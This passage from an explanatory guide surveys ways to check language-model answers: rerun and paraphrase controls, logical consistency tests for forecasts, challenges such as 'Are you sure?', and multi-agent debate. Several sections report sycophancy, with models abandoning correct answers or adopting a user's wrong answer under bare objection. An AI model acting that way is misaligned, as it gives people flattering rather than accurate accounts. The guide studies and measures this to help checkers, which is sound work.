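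An edit that changes a prompt's meaning also changes its wording, so it needs a paraphrase as a control as well as a rerun. *Compared to What?* (2026) edited medical prompts and compared the effects with those of reruns and paraphrases. Some edits changed the answers more than rerunning did, but no more than a harmless paraphrase did. With only reruns as a control, these changes would have looked like evidence about the model's medical judgement.

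Reruns also make it possible to measure how much a premise matters. The method in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) starts with ten runs of the original prompt and continues only if at least 70% of them give the same answer. It then removes one part of the prompt, runs the rest and calculates:

effect = (share giving that answer before − share giving it after) ÷ share before

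If the model credits the breakfast club in nine of ten runs with the Hillside figures and in only six of ten without them, the effect is (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.9 = 0.33. An effect of 0 means the answer was just as common without the premise, and 1 means the answer never appeared without it.

### Answers that change when they should not

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, a well-known early test of this kind, in 2024. It turns 100 school mathematics problems into templates, so that a program can change the names and numbers but keep the solution method (*LPDS*, 2026). In another version, the researchers inserted irrelevant clauses, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026). Many readers took such results as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

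The evidence that models do worse when a problem's names and numbers are changed was weaker than it seemed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a statistically significant effect in only eight. The templates used to generate the new versions also tended to produce larger numbers than the original problems, which can make the arithmetic harder even when the logic stays the same. The larger numbers accounted for some or all of the decline in several models.

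Stronger models now do much better on the same material. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and found that distracting text caused only GPT-4o mini to collapse. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American competition for school students. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%. A checker therefore can't infer that one strong model is stable because another is. Models generally handled word substitutions well. Open models did worst with distorted syntax and visual encodings, which are unlikely to appear in a policy analysis.

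In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested changes that are more common in ordinary use. They altered questions from six multiple-choice tests and two tests with open answers. An AI judge, backed by human annotators for the riskiest edits, found that 99.8% of the altered questions it read kept all the information needed to answer. The table shows the loss of accuracy on the multiple-choice tests, in percentage points.

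| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Symbols or spaces around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure comes from the most damaging edit in its group, so a typical edit does less harm. Paraphrasing, the edit a checker would use most often, had little effect except on GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Asking Claude to reason step by step improved its accuracy but barely made it more robust. Three of the worst word-level edits still lowered its score by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without the reasoning.

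Average accuracy can hide flips, because a question that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in a model's results into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to the model answering the same question correctly in some forms and incorrectly in others. Suppose a model answers two questions in four wordings each, getting the first right every time and the second right twice. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the total variance is 0.1875. The variance within each question is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125. The share due to wording is 0.125 ÷ 0.1875, or two thirds.

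In the study, this share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. The same problem affects their finding that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, since rerunning the test could also swap two models with nearly the same score.

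### Answers that survive a broken argument

Le and colleagues also looked for the opposite failure. They tested four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on 230 questions from each of four tests. In some trials they altered the question, and in others they altered one step of the model's written reasoning before it answered. Gemini 3 Flash rated how strongly each edit should affect the answer, from 0 for no effect to 3 for an edit that clearly supports a different option. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.89 with a human annotator's.

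Both failures appeared. Question edits rated 0 often flipped more than 20% of the answers. Yet on science questions, Llama 3 8B changed its answer after only 29% of the strong edits to its reasoning that supported another option, compared with 84% of the strong edits to the question. This suggests that the model's answer depended much more on the question than on the reasoning it had written.

The 29% is based on few cases, because for most models less than 10% of the edits to the reasoning were strong. More than half were weak, although an earlier study had used the same edits on the assumption that they would change the answers. Weak edits give a model no good reason to change its answer, so a test that uses them makes the model look unresponsive.

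Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, also altered reasoning steps, but they counted an unchanged answer as a success. They took the start of a correct solution to a school mathematics problem, altered it in one of five ways and asked a model to finish it. Each of the 13 models attempted 100 problems for each kind of alteration.

| Alteration | Average accuracy with the correct steps | Average accuracy with the altered steps |
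|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Different units | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| False statement attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 97.8% | 97.4% |

A wrong calculation hurt small models much more than large ones. Ministral 3B's accuracy fell from 80% to 22%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99% to 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's didn't fall. The figures for different units are less reliable, because many problems didn't specify a unit and a correct answer in seconds could be counted as wrong.

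The two studies disagree about what a stable answer means because a model can ignore an altered step for good or bad reasons. In one problem, Aravindan and Kejriwal changed $40 − $7 = $33 to $40 − $7 = $89. Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake, recalculated and reached the right answer. If a model accepts the altered step but still gives its original answer, the stated reasoning did not produce that answer. The checker has to read the response to tell these cases apart. Altering a fact in the source material is a clearer test because the original answer is no longer correct.

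Asking a model which facts its answer depends on is quicker than changing the question, but unreliable. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading fact to a mathematics problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When the researchers showed each model the edited prompt and asked whether the edit would change its answer, both answered no. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, but the models' predictions about themselves were also far from perfect across a wider set of tasks.

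### Tests in medicine and safety decisions

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models by withholding images, reformatting questions, changing the incorrect answer choices and swapping one image for another. Models with similar scores on standard medical tests responded very differently to these changes. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model is using the patient's scan. It may be able to guess the answer from the text.

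*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) stress-tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max in several ways. In a test of recognising contradictions, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement in five of 40 cases that the other three models got right. All four had the same flip rate, about 5%, when deciding which problem was most urgent. Forty cases are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that stability on one kind of clinical judgement doesn't carry over to another.

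*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) used both kinds of edit on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to decide whether to look for evidence of a safety problem and then whether to halt a deployment. In one test, the researchers presented the same background evidence as the discovery of a report. This added no information about how likely or severe the problem was, but it flipped 48% to 80% of decisions in 25 borderline cases selected for each model. Across all scenarios, changing how the evidence reached the model left 74% to 97% of decisions the same.

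When the researchers made the problem harder to mitigate, all four models correctly switched to halting the deployment in every targeted case. A model can still be swayed by presentation even if it responds correctly to an important fact, so the checker needs to test for both.

### Checks that need no answer key

For some edits, logic alone determines how the original and new answers must relate. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A checker doesn't need to know the tournament's result to see that two forecasts conflict, although the conflict doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

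Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for systems that may know more than the people checking them. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating the board doesn't change either player's prospects. Leela's evaluations usually agreed after a rotation or similar change, but in rare cases its estimated chance of winning changed by as much as 69%. A search for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

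The same researchers asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it denied bail but then granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. Each pair of decisions is clearly unreasonable, even to someone who doesn't know whether the suspect should have been granted bail.

The simplest rule for probabilities is that those of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that absences at Oakfield will fall next year and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that they will not. The total is 110%. Anyone who bought a bet paying $1 on each outcome at those prices would spend $1.10 and get back $1 whatever happened.

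Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this guaranteed profit into a measure of inconsistency. They assume a market in which prices move as people trade. If p is the probability of the claim and q the probability of its negation:

violation = −2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For the Oakfield forecasts, the two square roots are √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.548 and √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.447. They add up to 0.995, so the violation is −2 × log(0.995), or about 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of one by 0.10, but their violation is about 0.057, because errors matter more to a bettor when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

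Paleka and colleagues used ten rules and counted a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites. Another rule covers conditional forecasts. If absences have a 60% chance of falling, and the council has a 50% chance of extending the club if they do, the chance of both must be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. o1-mini failed this check 41% of the time.

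How the checker obtains the probabilities affects the result. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities Qwen3.8-27B gave a claim and its negation added up to one. The total was off by more than 0.1 in 66.5% of pairs when the researchers read the probabilities from the model's first token, but in only 11.9% when the model wrote them out as numbers. Related questions should also go into separate conversations. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models gave consistent forecasts, but its tests compared outcomes of the same event, such as Bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. A model that sees both outcomes together can easily make its forecasts consistent.

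### How well instability predicts error

Inconsistent models tend to be worse forecasters. Paleka and colleagues compared each model's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened. Across all ten rules, the correlation was 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for questions based on news articles. For the conditional rule it was 0.92 and 0.71. The negation rule was unreliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. These correlations compare models with each other, and better models may be both more accurate and more consistent. They don't show that an inconsistent answer is more likely to be wrong than a consistent one from the same model.

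*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models' probabilities obeyed the law of total probability. For the breakfast club, the law requires the chance of absences falling to equal the chance that they fall if the club continues, times the chance that it continues, plus the chance that they fall if it closes, times the chance that it closes. Within every model, the answers that violated the law most had two to five times the error of coherent ones. Two models were within about two percentage points of the law on average, but some of the other models' violations persisted when the researchers reworded the questions, and more sampling would not remove those.

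*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) tested a model that chooses an option without writing any text, giving it each multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders. The model gave the same answer in all four orders on 62.6% of the cybersecurity questions. It was wrong on 21.3% of those questions and on 62.5% of the ones where its answer changed. Flagging every question where the answer changed would therefore catch about 64% of the errors, with a precision of 62.5%.

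Part of this link comes from how it is measured. Correct answers to the four versions must all pick the same option, while wrong answers can be spread over several, so a model that is guessing will tend to be both unstable and wrong. In a simulation with the same accuracy and consistency but no preference for any position, the difference in error rates was even larger. The link therefore doesn't show that sensitivity to option order causes errors, but it is still useful to a checker, who only needs to know which answers are more likely to be wrong.

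Stable answers account for the other 36% of the errors. A model may be stable because it repeats a self-consistent error or because its answers are always noncommittal. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that forecasts 50% for everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency rules, the forecasts broke those rules less often but did not reliably become more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports gains in both consistency and accuracy with a method that also uses the reasoning behind each conflicting forecast. A person can check this reasoning by hand. If a model gives 60% and 50% to opposite claims, comparing the two explanations may reveal a fact that appears in only one of them.

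## Challenging the answer with pushback and counterarguments

A checker can also dispute the answer instead of changing the question. This takes only one more message in the same chat, but a model may change its answer simply because the user objected, which makes the result hard to interpret.

### Five kinds of challenge

In the previous section's example, a model concluded that a breakfast club had probably reduced absences at Oakfield School, because absences barely changed at Hillside School, which had no club. The table lists five challenges to that conclusion, starting with one that gives the model almost no information and ending with a request to build the whole opposing case.

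| Challenge | What the model receives | What the reply can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | A hint of doubt | Whether the answer survives a second attempt |
| "That is wrong." | A claim of error with no reason | Whether a bare objection is enough to change the answer |
| "I think a milder winter explains it." | A rival answer | Whether the model can judge an answer it did not produce |
| "Oakfield had a flu outbreak in the autumn and Hillside did not." | A reason | Whether the model weighs new evidence sensibly |
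| "Give the strongest case that the club did not reduce absences." | An instruction to object | Facts and explanations that the analysis left out |

A milder winter should have reduced absences at Hillside too, so a model that accepts that explanation is ignoring the comparison. The flu outbreak is a much better objection, and the schools' records would show whether it happened. If it did, the conclusion should weaken.

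Sycophancy complicates all five. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that human raters, and models trained on their judgements, sometimes rated an agreeable answer above a correct one. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues tested ten models on seven tasks and reported that challenges such as "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average and lowered accuracy.

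### The flip-rate ratio

A model that merely defers will change right and wrong answers at about the same rate. One that finds real flaws will change wrong answers more often. With questions whose answers are known, a checker can measure the difference:

flip-rate ratio = share of wrong answers that change ÷ share of right answers that change

If the ratio is 1, a change in the answer is not evidence about whether the original was wrong. If the ratio is below 1, a change is evidence that the original answer was right.

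Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They then followed up each answer with "Are you sure?" and, separately, with "You are wrong!" After "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 right answers to 174, while GPT-5.2 went from 133 to 67. Their counts give these ratios:

| Challenge and model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Ratio |
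|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 of 31 (22.6%) | 2 of 169 (1.2%) | 19.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 69 (14.5%) | 9 of 131 (6.9%) | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12 of 127 (9.4%) | 6 of 73 (8.2%) | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 67 (9.0%) | 72 of 133 (54.1%) | 0.17 |
| "You are wrong!" | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 31 (35.5%) | 14 of 169 (8.3%) | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18 of 127 (14.2%) | 14 of 73 (19.2%) | 0.74 |
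| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 67 (16.4%) | 30 of 133 (22.6%) | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 of 69 (15.9%) | 93 of 131 (71.0%) | 0.22 |

Multiplying the ratio by the initial odds of a wrong answer gives the odds that a changed answer was originally wrong. Gemini's initial odds were 31 to 169, or 0.18, and multiplying by its ratio of 19.1 gives about 3.5. This matches the counts, since seven of its nine changes after "Are you sure?" were corrections. Only six of GPT-5.2's 78 changes were corrections.

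Accuracy can rise even when a model loses right answers at a higher rate than it corrects wrong ones. This happened with Llama 4 Scout, which went from 73 right answers to 77 after being told "You are wrong!" It had so many wrong answers at the start that the lower rate of correction still produced more gains than losses.

The wording of the challenge affected the models differently. Claude kept most of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but lost 71% of them when told it was wrong. GPT-5.2 did worse when asked whether it was sure than when told it was wrong.

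When a model changed a wrong answer, Saadat and Nemzer counted the change only if the new answer was right. A switch from one wrong answer to another would also alert a checker, so the true flip-rate ratios may be higher. If GPT-5.2 had changed every wrong answer after "Are you sure?", its ratio would be 1.8. Gemini's ratio of 19.1 is uncertain because it depends on only two lost correct answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 88. The test also had no neutral follow-up such as "Please answer again", so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the changes.

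Asking a model to rate its confidence avoids the pressure of a challenge. Saadat and Nemzer asked for a number from 1 to 100, which they added to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong. Gemini's score of 13,795 doesn't show that it was less confident when it was wrong, although they describe it as well calibrated on that basis. With its 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, a rating of 100 every time would have scored 13,800. GPT-5.2 scored 8,543, compared with 6,600 for a constant rating of 100, so its ratings did help to separate right answers from wrong ones, even though its answers were easy to overturn.

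### Objections with and without an answer

Many objections both tell the model it is wrong and offer a different answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the two separately. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 7B answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly and then received one of several follow-ups.

| Follow-up | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, and says to change only if sure | 0 | 5 |
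| Objects without naming an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer without objecting | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(Most of the losses after a follow-up that named the right answer came from the way a program scored the replies.)

After an empty challenge, one that offers no alternative, Qwen corrected 12 of its 81 wrong answers (15%) and lost 71 of its 119 right ones (60%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.25. Tran concludes that an empty challenge breaks right answers but does not repair wrong ones, though Qwen's correction rate was not far below the 23% for Gemini after "Are you sure?" Gemini improved mainly because it kept nearly all its right answers.

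The type of question may explain part of this difference. A model can work through a mathematics problem again, but thinking longer is less likely to help it recall a name. Tran tested mostly small models, asked for short answers and never prompted the models to reason again. Tran does not claim that step-by-step reconsideration would fail. But the type of question can't be the whole explanation, because the same challenge on the same problems helped Gemini, while GPT-5.2 lost over half its right answers.

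Some errors also persisted through every attempt to make the model reconsider. Tran kept asking Qwen about the 81 questions it had answered wrong, and by the fifth turn Qwen had corrected only two. Starting a new chat corrected none. When given the option to abstain, Qwen abstained on 94% of the questions it had answered wrong, but also on 62% of those it had answered right. When Tran named the correct answer, Qwen corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. A checker who already knew the answer would not need to ask, but one who doesn't can get a rival answer from a second model or a document.

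### Suggesting a rival answer

SycEval, a test of sycophancy, reported that models yield more often when the user objects before they answer than after. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed that SycEval's two milder objections named an answer only when they came before the model's reply. They added versions that named an answer and came after the reply. Across their tests, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both the early and late objections named an answer, three of the five comparisons showed the reverse of SycEval's result.

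The table gives their multiple-choice results for objections made after the model had answered. The user named a wrong answer when the model's original answer was right, and the right answer when the original was wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected, none named | Wrong answers corrected, right one named | Right answers lost, none named | Right answers lost, wrong one named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
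| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 77.8% | 18.5% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.8% | 42.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 96.0% | 29.3% | 59.2% |

Suggesting an answer was a useful test for Qwen3, which accepted 42% of the right suggestions and almost none of the wrong ones. Llama accepted 96.0% of the right suggestions and 59.2% of the wrong ones. If the user were right on half the questions and the model were right on the other half, 98% of Qwen3's changes would lead to the right answer, compared with 62% of Llama's (0.960 ÷ (0.960 + 0.592)).

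An argument can be persuasive without containing any reasoning. SycEval uses four levels of objection, adding to the mildest a claim of expertise, then a justification, then an invented citation. The justification is a stock sentence saying that the standard treatment yields the user's answer. In written answers to mathematics and medical questions, Llama gave the user's answer 58.9% of the time after the mildest objection, 61.6% after the claim of expertise, 78.4% after the justification and 83.3% after the citation. Every version of the objection names an answer only from the justification onward, which probably explains much of the large jump at that step.

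Real documents can also mislead a model. Tran gave four models a sentence from a document about each question they had persistently answered wrongly. The models corrected 67% to 76% of their errors when the sentence contained the answer, but only 2% to 12% when it didn't. A sentence without the answer also made them abandon 22% to 70% of their correct answers.

Putting the rival answer in a new conversation sometimes helps. When Gupta and colleagues did this, the share of right answers lost fell from 59.2% to 22.7% for Llama and from 43.5% to 24.6% for Qwen2.5, but rose from 1.0% to 6.9% for Qwen3. The placement of a formatting instruction can also matter. In another test, Llama lost 54.7% of its right answers when the request for a concise reply came with the objection, and 42.8% when it came with the original question. All three models are small, so the figures may not hold for frontier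 systems.

### Fourteen models under six types of objection

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models, 14 in all, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The models answered 210 questions asking for facts, explanations or advice, and then replied to the objections that suited each question. The researchers challenged the answer's truth, its evidence or its agreement with established knowledge, questioned the model's competence or right to give advice, or objected that its advice might do harm.

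The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of the 32,340 replies, softened it in 18.4%, abandoned it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. A third of the replies contained an apology, but 59% of those left the claim unchanged. The checker therefore has to compare the old and new conclusions instead of relying on a phrase like "you're absolutely right". A language model labelled the replies and agreed with a human expert on what happened to the claim 71% of the time. They disagreed mostly because degrees of softening are hard to tell apart.

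Models kept their claims more often when asked for evidence than they did under the average objection, by 9.4 percentage points for advice and 4.8 for facts. When told that its facts were wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 22.8 points more often than its own average, while DeepSeek 7B kept its claim 25.0 points less often than its own.

GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8% of replies, the lowest rate of the 14 models, but it had given up more than half its right answers in Saadat and Nemzer's test. The problems in that test were harder, and GPT-5.2 got a third of them wrong at first. In the 14-model study, about 96% of the models' answers to factual questions were right before anyone objected. A model's flip rate on easy factual questions can therefore be a poor guide to how it will respond on a difficult analysis. Because so few answers started out wrong, the study also provides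 little evidence of how often objections correct mistakes.

Only 12% of the replies supported the claim with a named source. The models could not search the web or open documents during the test, so a checker would need to look up even those sources before trusting them.

### Assigned dissent among people

In October 1973, US intelligence agencies failed to warn that Egypt and Syria were about to attack Israel. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, asked his staff to find a regular way to challenge consensus. They tried a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and in November 1974 they set out options ranging from an occasional challenger to a new office.

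Most of the officials they interviewed opposed a permanent devil's advocate. Some argued that anyone given the role would take increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knew it was a role. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing assessment that the agencies had no grounds to think correct. Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, thought a challenger should alert analysts to what they had overlooked, not present a rival view to their readers. He valued a different perspective in a challenger more than expertise.

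In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed, as a compromise, that a devil's advocate work only on papers that were unusually important, controversial or likely to do serious damage if wrong. There is no known record that Colby acted on the proposal.

The agencies later adopted devil's advocacy and other structured techniques more widely, especially after their mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, but rarely tested whether they worked. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, found only a few relevant experiments, with mixed results. In one, a method for comparing competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only among people without a professional background in intelligence. In the review's own small sample of intelligence papers, those that used structured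 techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, but this doesn't establish that the techniques made the conclusions more accurate.

Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which devil's advocacy did not necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. One possible reason is that an assigned objection is easy to dismiss, because the dissenter has to object even if nothing is wrong. Colleagues have more reason to look again when someone objects sincerely, because that person thinks something looks wrong.

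### A model told to object

The same problem arises with a model. It will usually produce a case against a conclusion when asked for the strongest one, whether the conclusion is right or wrong, so the existence of an objection is little evidence that the conclusion is wrong. A weak objection may also reassure the user that the conclusion has been tested.

*CAP-CoT* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses bad arguments to improve the instructions given to a model. The model first solves a problem. It is then prompted to write a plausible but flawed solution, for example by skipping a necessary step, using a related but incorrect concept or hiding a gap behind vague language. Models can evidently write fluent but flawed arguments on request, so an objection's fluency is no reason to accept it.

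Chen and colleagues then have the model compare the two solutions and keep only comments that identify a weakness with explicit evidence. One of their examples, which anyone can check, is that a solution keeps x = 2 after squaring both sides of an equation, although that value is outside the allowed range. A comment such as "the reasoning may be incomplete" would fit almost any solution and gives a checker nothing to verify.

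Some of the intelligence officials' concerns matter less with a model, because it has no career to protect and asking it for an objection takes a minute and doesn't require a new office. But Shryock's point about perspective still applies, and is another reason to use a different model for important conclusions.

### A protocol for one conclusion

The studies above suggest a procedure, although none of them tested it as a whole.

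1. Start a fresh session. Give the model the evidence and the conclusion, without saying who wrote the conclusion or whether you agree with it.
2. Ask for the strongest reason to reject the conclusion. Ask the model to point to a specific fact, figure or step, and allow it to answer that it has found no good reason.
3. In another fresh session, replace the conclusion with its opposite and keep the rest of the prompt the same.
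4. Compare the reasons from the two sessions. Keep only those that are new to the analysis and that someone could check.
5. Check each remaining reason against a document, a calculation or a person who knows the field, and revise the conclusion only if the reason holds up.

A fresh session removes the pressure to agree with the user in an ongoing conversation, but Tran's results show that it won't necessarily correct the model's errors. Asking the model to challenge the opposite conclusion too reveals whether it objects to whatever it receives. If it raises the same weakness both times, such as a comparison of only two terms, the evidence may be too thin to support either conclusion.

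The last two steps protect against both deference and invented objections, because the model's verdict doesn't count. An apology, a new confidence score or a reversal without a reason doesn't change the conclusion. This means the checker will also ignore some reversals to the right answer, because the model can't give a verifiable reason for them. If the flip-rate ratio for that model and kind of question is well above 1, an unexplained reversal is still a reason to recheck the conclusion.

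The model might challenge the claim that the club reduced absences at Oakfield by suggesting that absences there may fall every spring. It might challenge the opposite claim by citing Hillside, where absences hardly changed. Only the first objection adds a new reason, because the analysis already includes the Hillside figures. The council can test that objection with the previous year's attendance records. If Oakfield's absences fell by about as much that spring, before the club existed, the figures no longer support the conclusion that the club reduced them.

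## Letting models debate one another toward an answer

In multi-agent debate, any objections come from other instances of the model, called agents, rather than from a person as in the last section. Researchers hope that an agent with a good reason will persuade the ones that made a mistake. There is usually less conflict than the name suggests. Unlike in the judged debates of the next section, the agents aren't assigned opposing sides, and they are typically prompted to use the other answers as advice.

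### The procedure and its first results

The standard version has five steps:

1. Each agent answers the question in its own conversation and gives its reasons.
2. A program sends each agent the other agents' answers and reasons, along with its own.
3. Each agent keeps or revises its answer and explains why.
4. The program repeats the exchange, usually for two or three rounds in all.
5. The program counts the final answers and returns the most common one.

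A debate with five agents and two rounds of revision takes 15 calls to the model, five for the first answers and ten for the revisions.

Yilun Du and colleagues presented the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). On six tests of reasoning and factual knowledge, including one on chess moves, debate beat a single model that reasoned step by step or reflected on its own answer. Debate also made the final answers less likely to include false claims about which the model was uncertain.

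A debate uses many more calls than one model working alone, so the right comparison is a vote among independent answers produced with the same number of calls, which is the self-consistency method from earlier. Some early studies reported gains over a vote, but Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that the scoring may have produced part of those gains. They ran Qwen2.5 7B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When a program extracted the answers by the rules from Du and colleagues' study, debate scored 75.3% and a vote 67.0%. When the agents had to state their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The older rules had evidently marked many correct answers as wrong, and had lowered the vote's score more than the debate's.

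### Five agents, worked through

Suppose five agents independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346. For four it is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and for all five it is 0.6⁵ = 0.078. The majority is therefore right 68.3% of the time.

If the agents discuss the question and then all copy one of them, chosen at random, the group is unanimous but right only if that agent was right, so its accuracy falls back to 60%. The average agent is as accurate as before, but the vote no longer helps because there are no independent answers left to count. If the agents all copied the majority instead, the group would stay at 68.3%, and its unanimity would add no evidence beyond the original three-to-two or four-to-one vote.

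In this example, debate improves on the majority vote only if it overturns wrong majorities at more than about twice the rate at which it overturns right ones. The majority is right but faces at least one dissenter 60.5% of the time, and it is wrong with at least one dissenter 30.7% of the time. If debate overturned 10% of both kinds of majority, the group would lose about six percentage points of accuracy and gain about three.

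Even that would not make it the best use of the calls. A vote among 15 independent answers would be right 78.7% of the time, so a debate with two rounds of revision has to beat 78.7%, not 68.3%. (As with Condorcet's jury, this holds only for questions that the model gets right more often than not.)

### Why discussion may not improve the average answer

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why debate so often fails to help. In their model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, a sequence of uncertain quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present value. For example, a gambler's money is a martingale if every bet is fair, because the expected total after the next bet is always the current total.

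The model gives each agent a positive number for every possible answer, and the agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these numbers as its parameters, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's number for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

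Let a be the number for the right answer and S the total, so that the agent's belief in the right answer is p = a ÷ S. If the agent reads n answers and c of them are right, then:

new belief = (a + c) ÷ (S + n)

When all the agents have the same belief p, the expected number of right answers is np. Since a = pS:

expected new belief = (pS + np) ÷ (S + n) = p

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, which gives a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. If four of them answer correctly, every agent's belief rises to (3 + 4) ÷ (5 + 5) = 0.7. If only two do, it falls to 0.5. The average belief across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, stays at 0.6.

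This result applies to the average agent. The majority vote can still get worse, because the agents have all been influenced by the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together. With these starting numbers, the majority is right 68.3% of the time before the discussion and 66.7% after one round.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. This holds if the agents are identical and all read one another, but it may not if they are arranged in a ring and read only their neighbours. For different models that all read one another, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for the group's pooled belief if every agent's numbers have the same total.

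The most important assumption is that agents only count answers. In the theorem's model, a calculation that exposes a mistake has the same effect as a bare assertion, although the purpose of a debate is to exchange reasons. The theorem therefore shows only that a debate can't be expected to help if the agents ignore each other's arguments. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents do.

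In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents' average accuracy changed little from round to round on most tests, as the theorem predicts. But Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time, while the average agent in the first round of debate was right only 54.0% of the time. The researchers' first round comes after the agents have exchanged answers once, so the exchange itself seems to have lowered accuracy, which the theorem doesn't predict.

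### Results on seven tests

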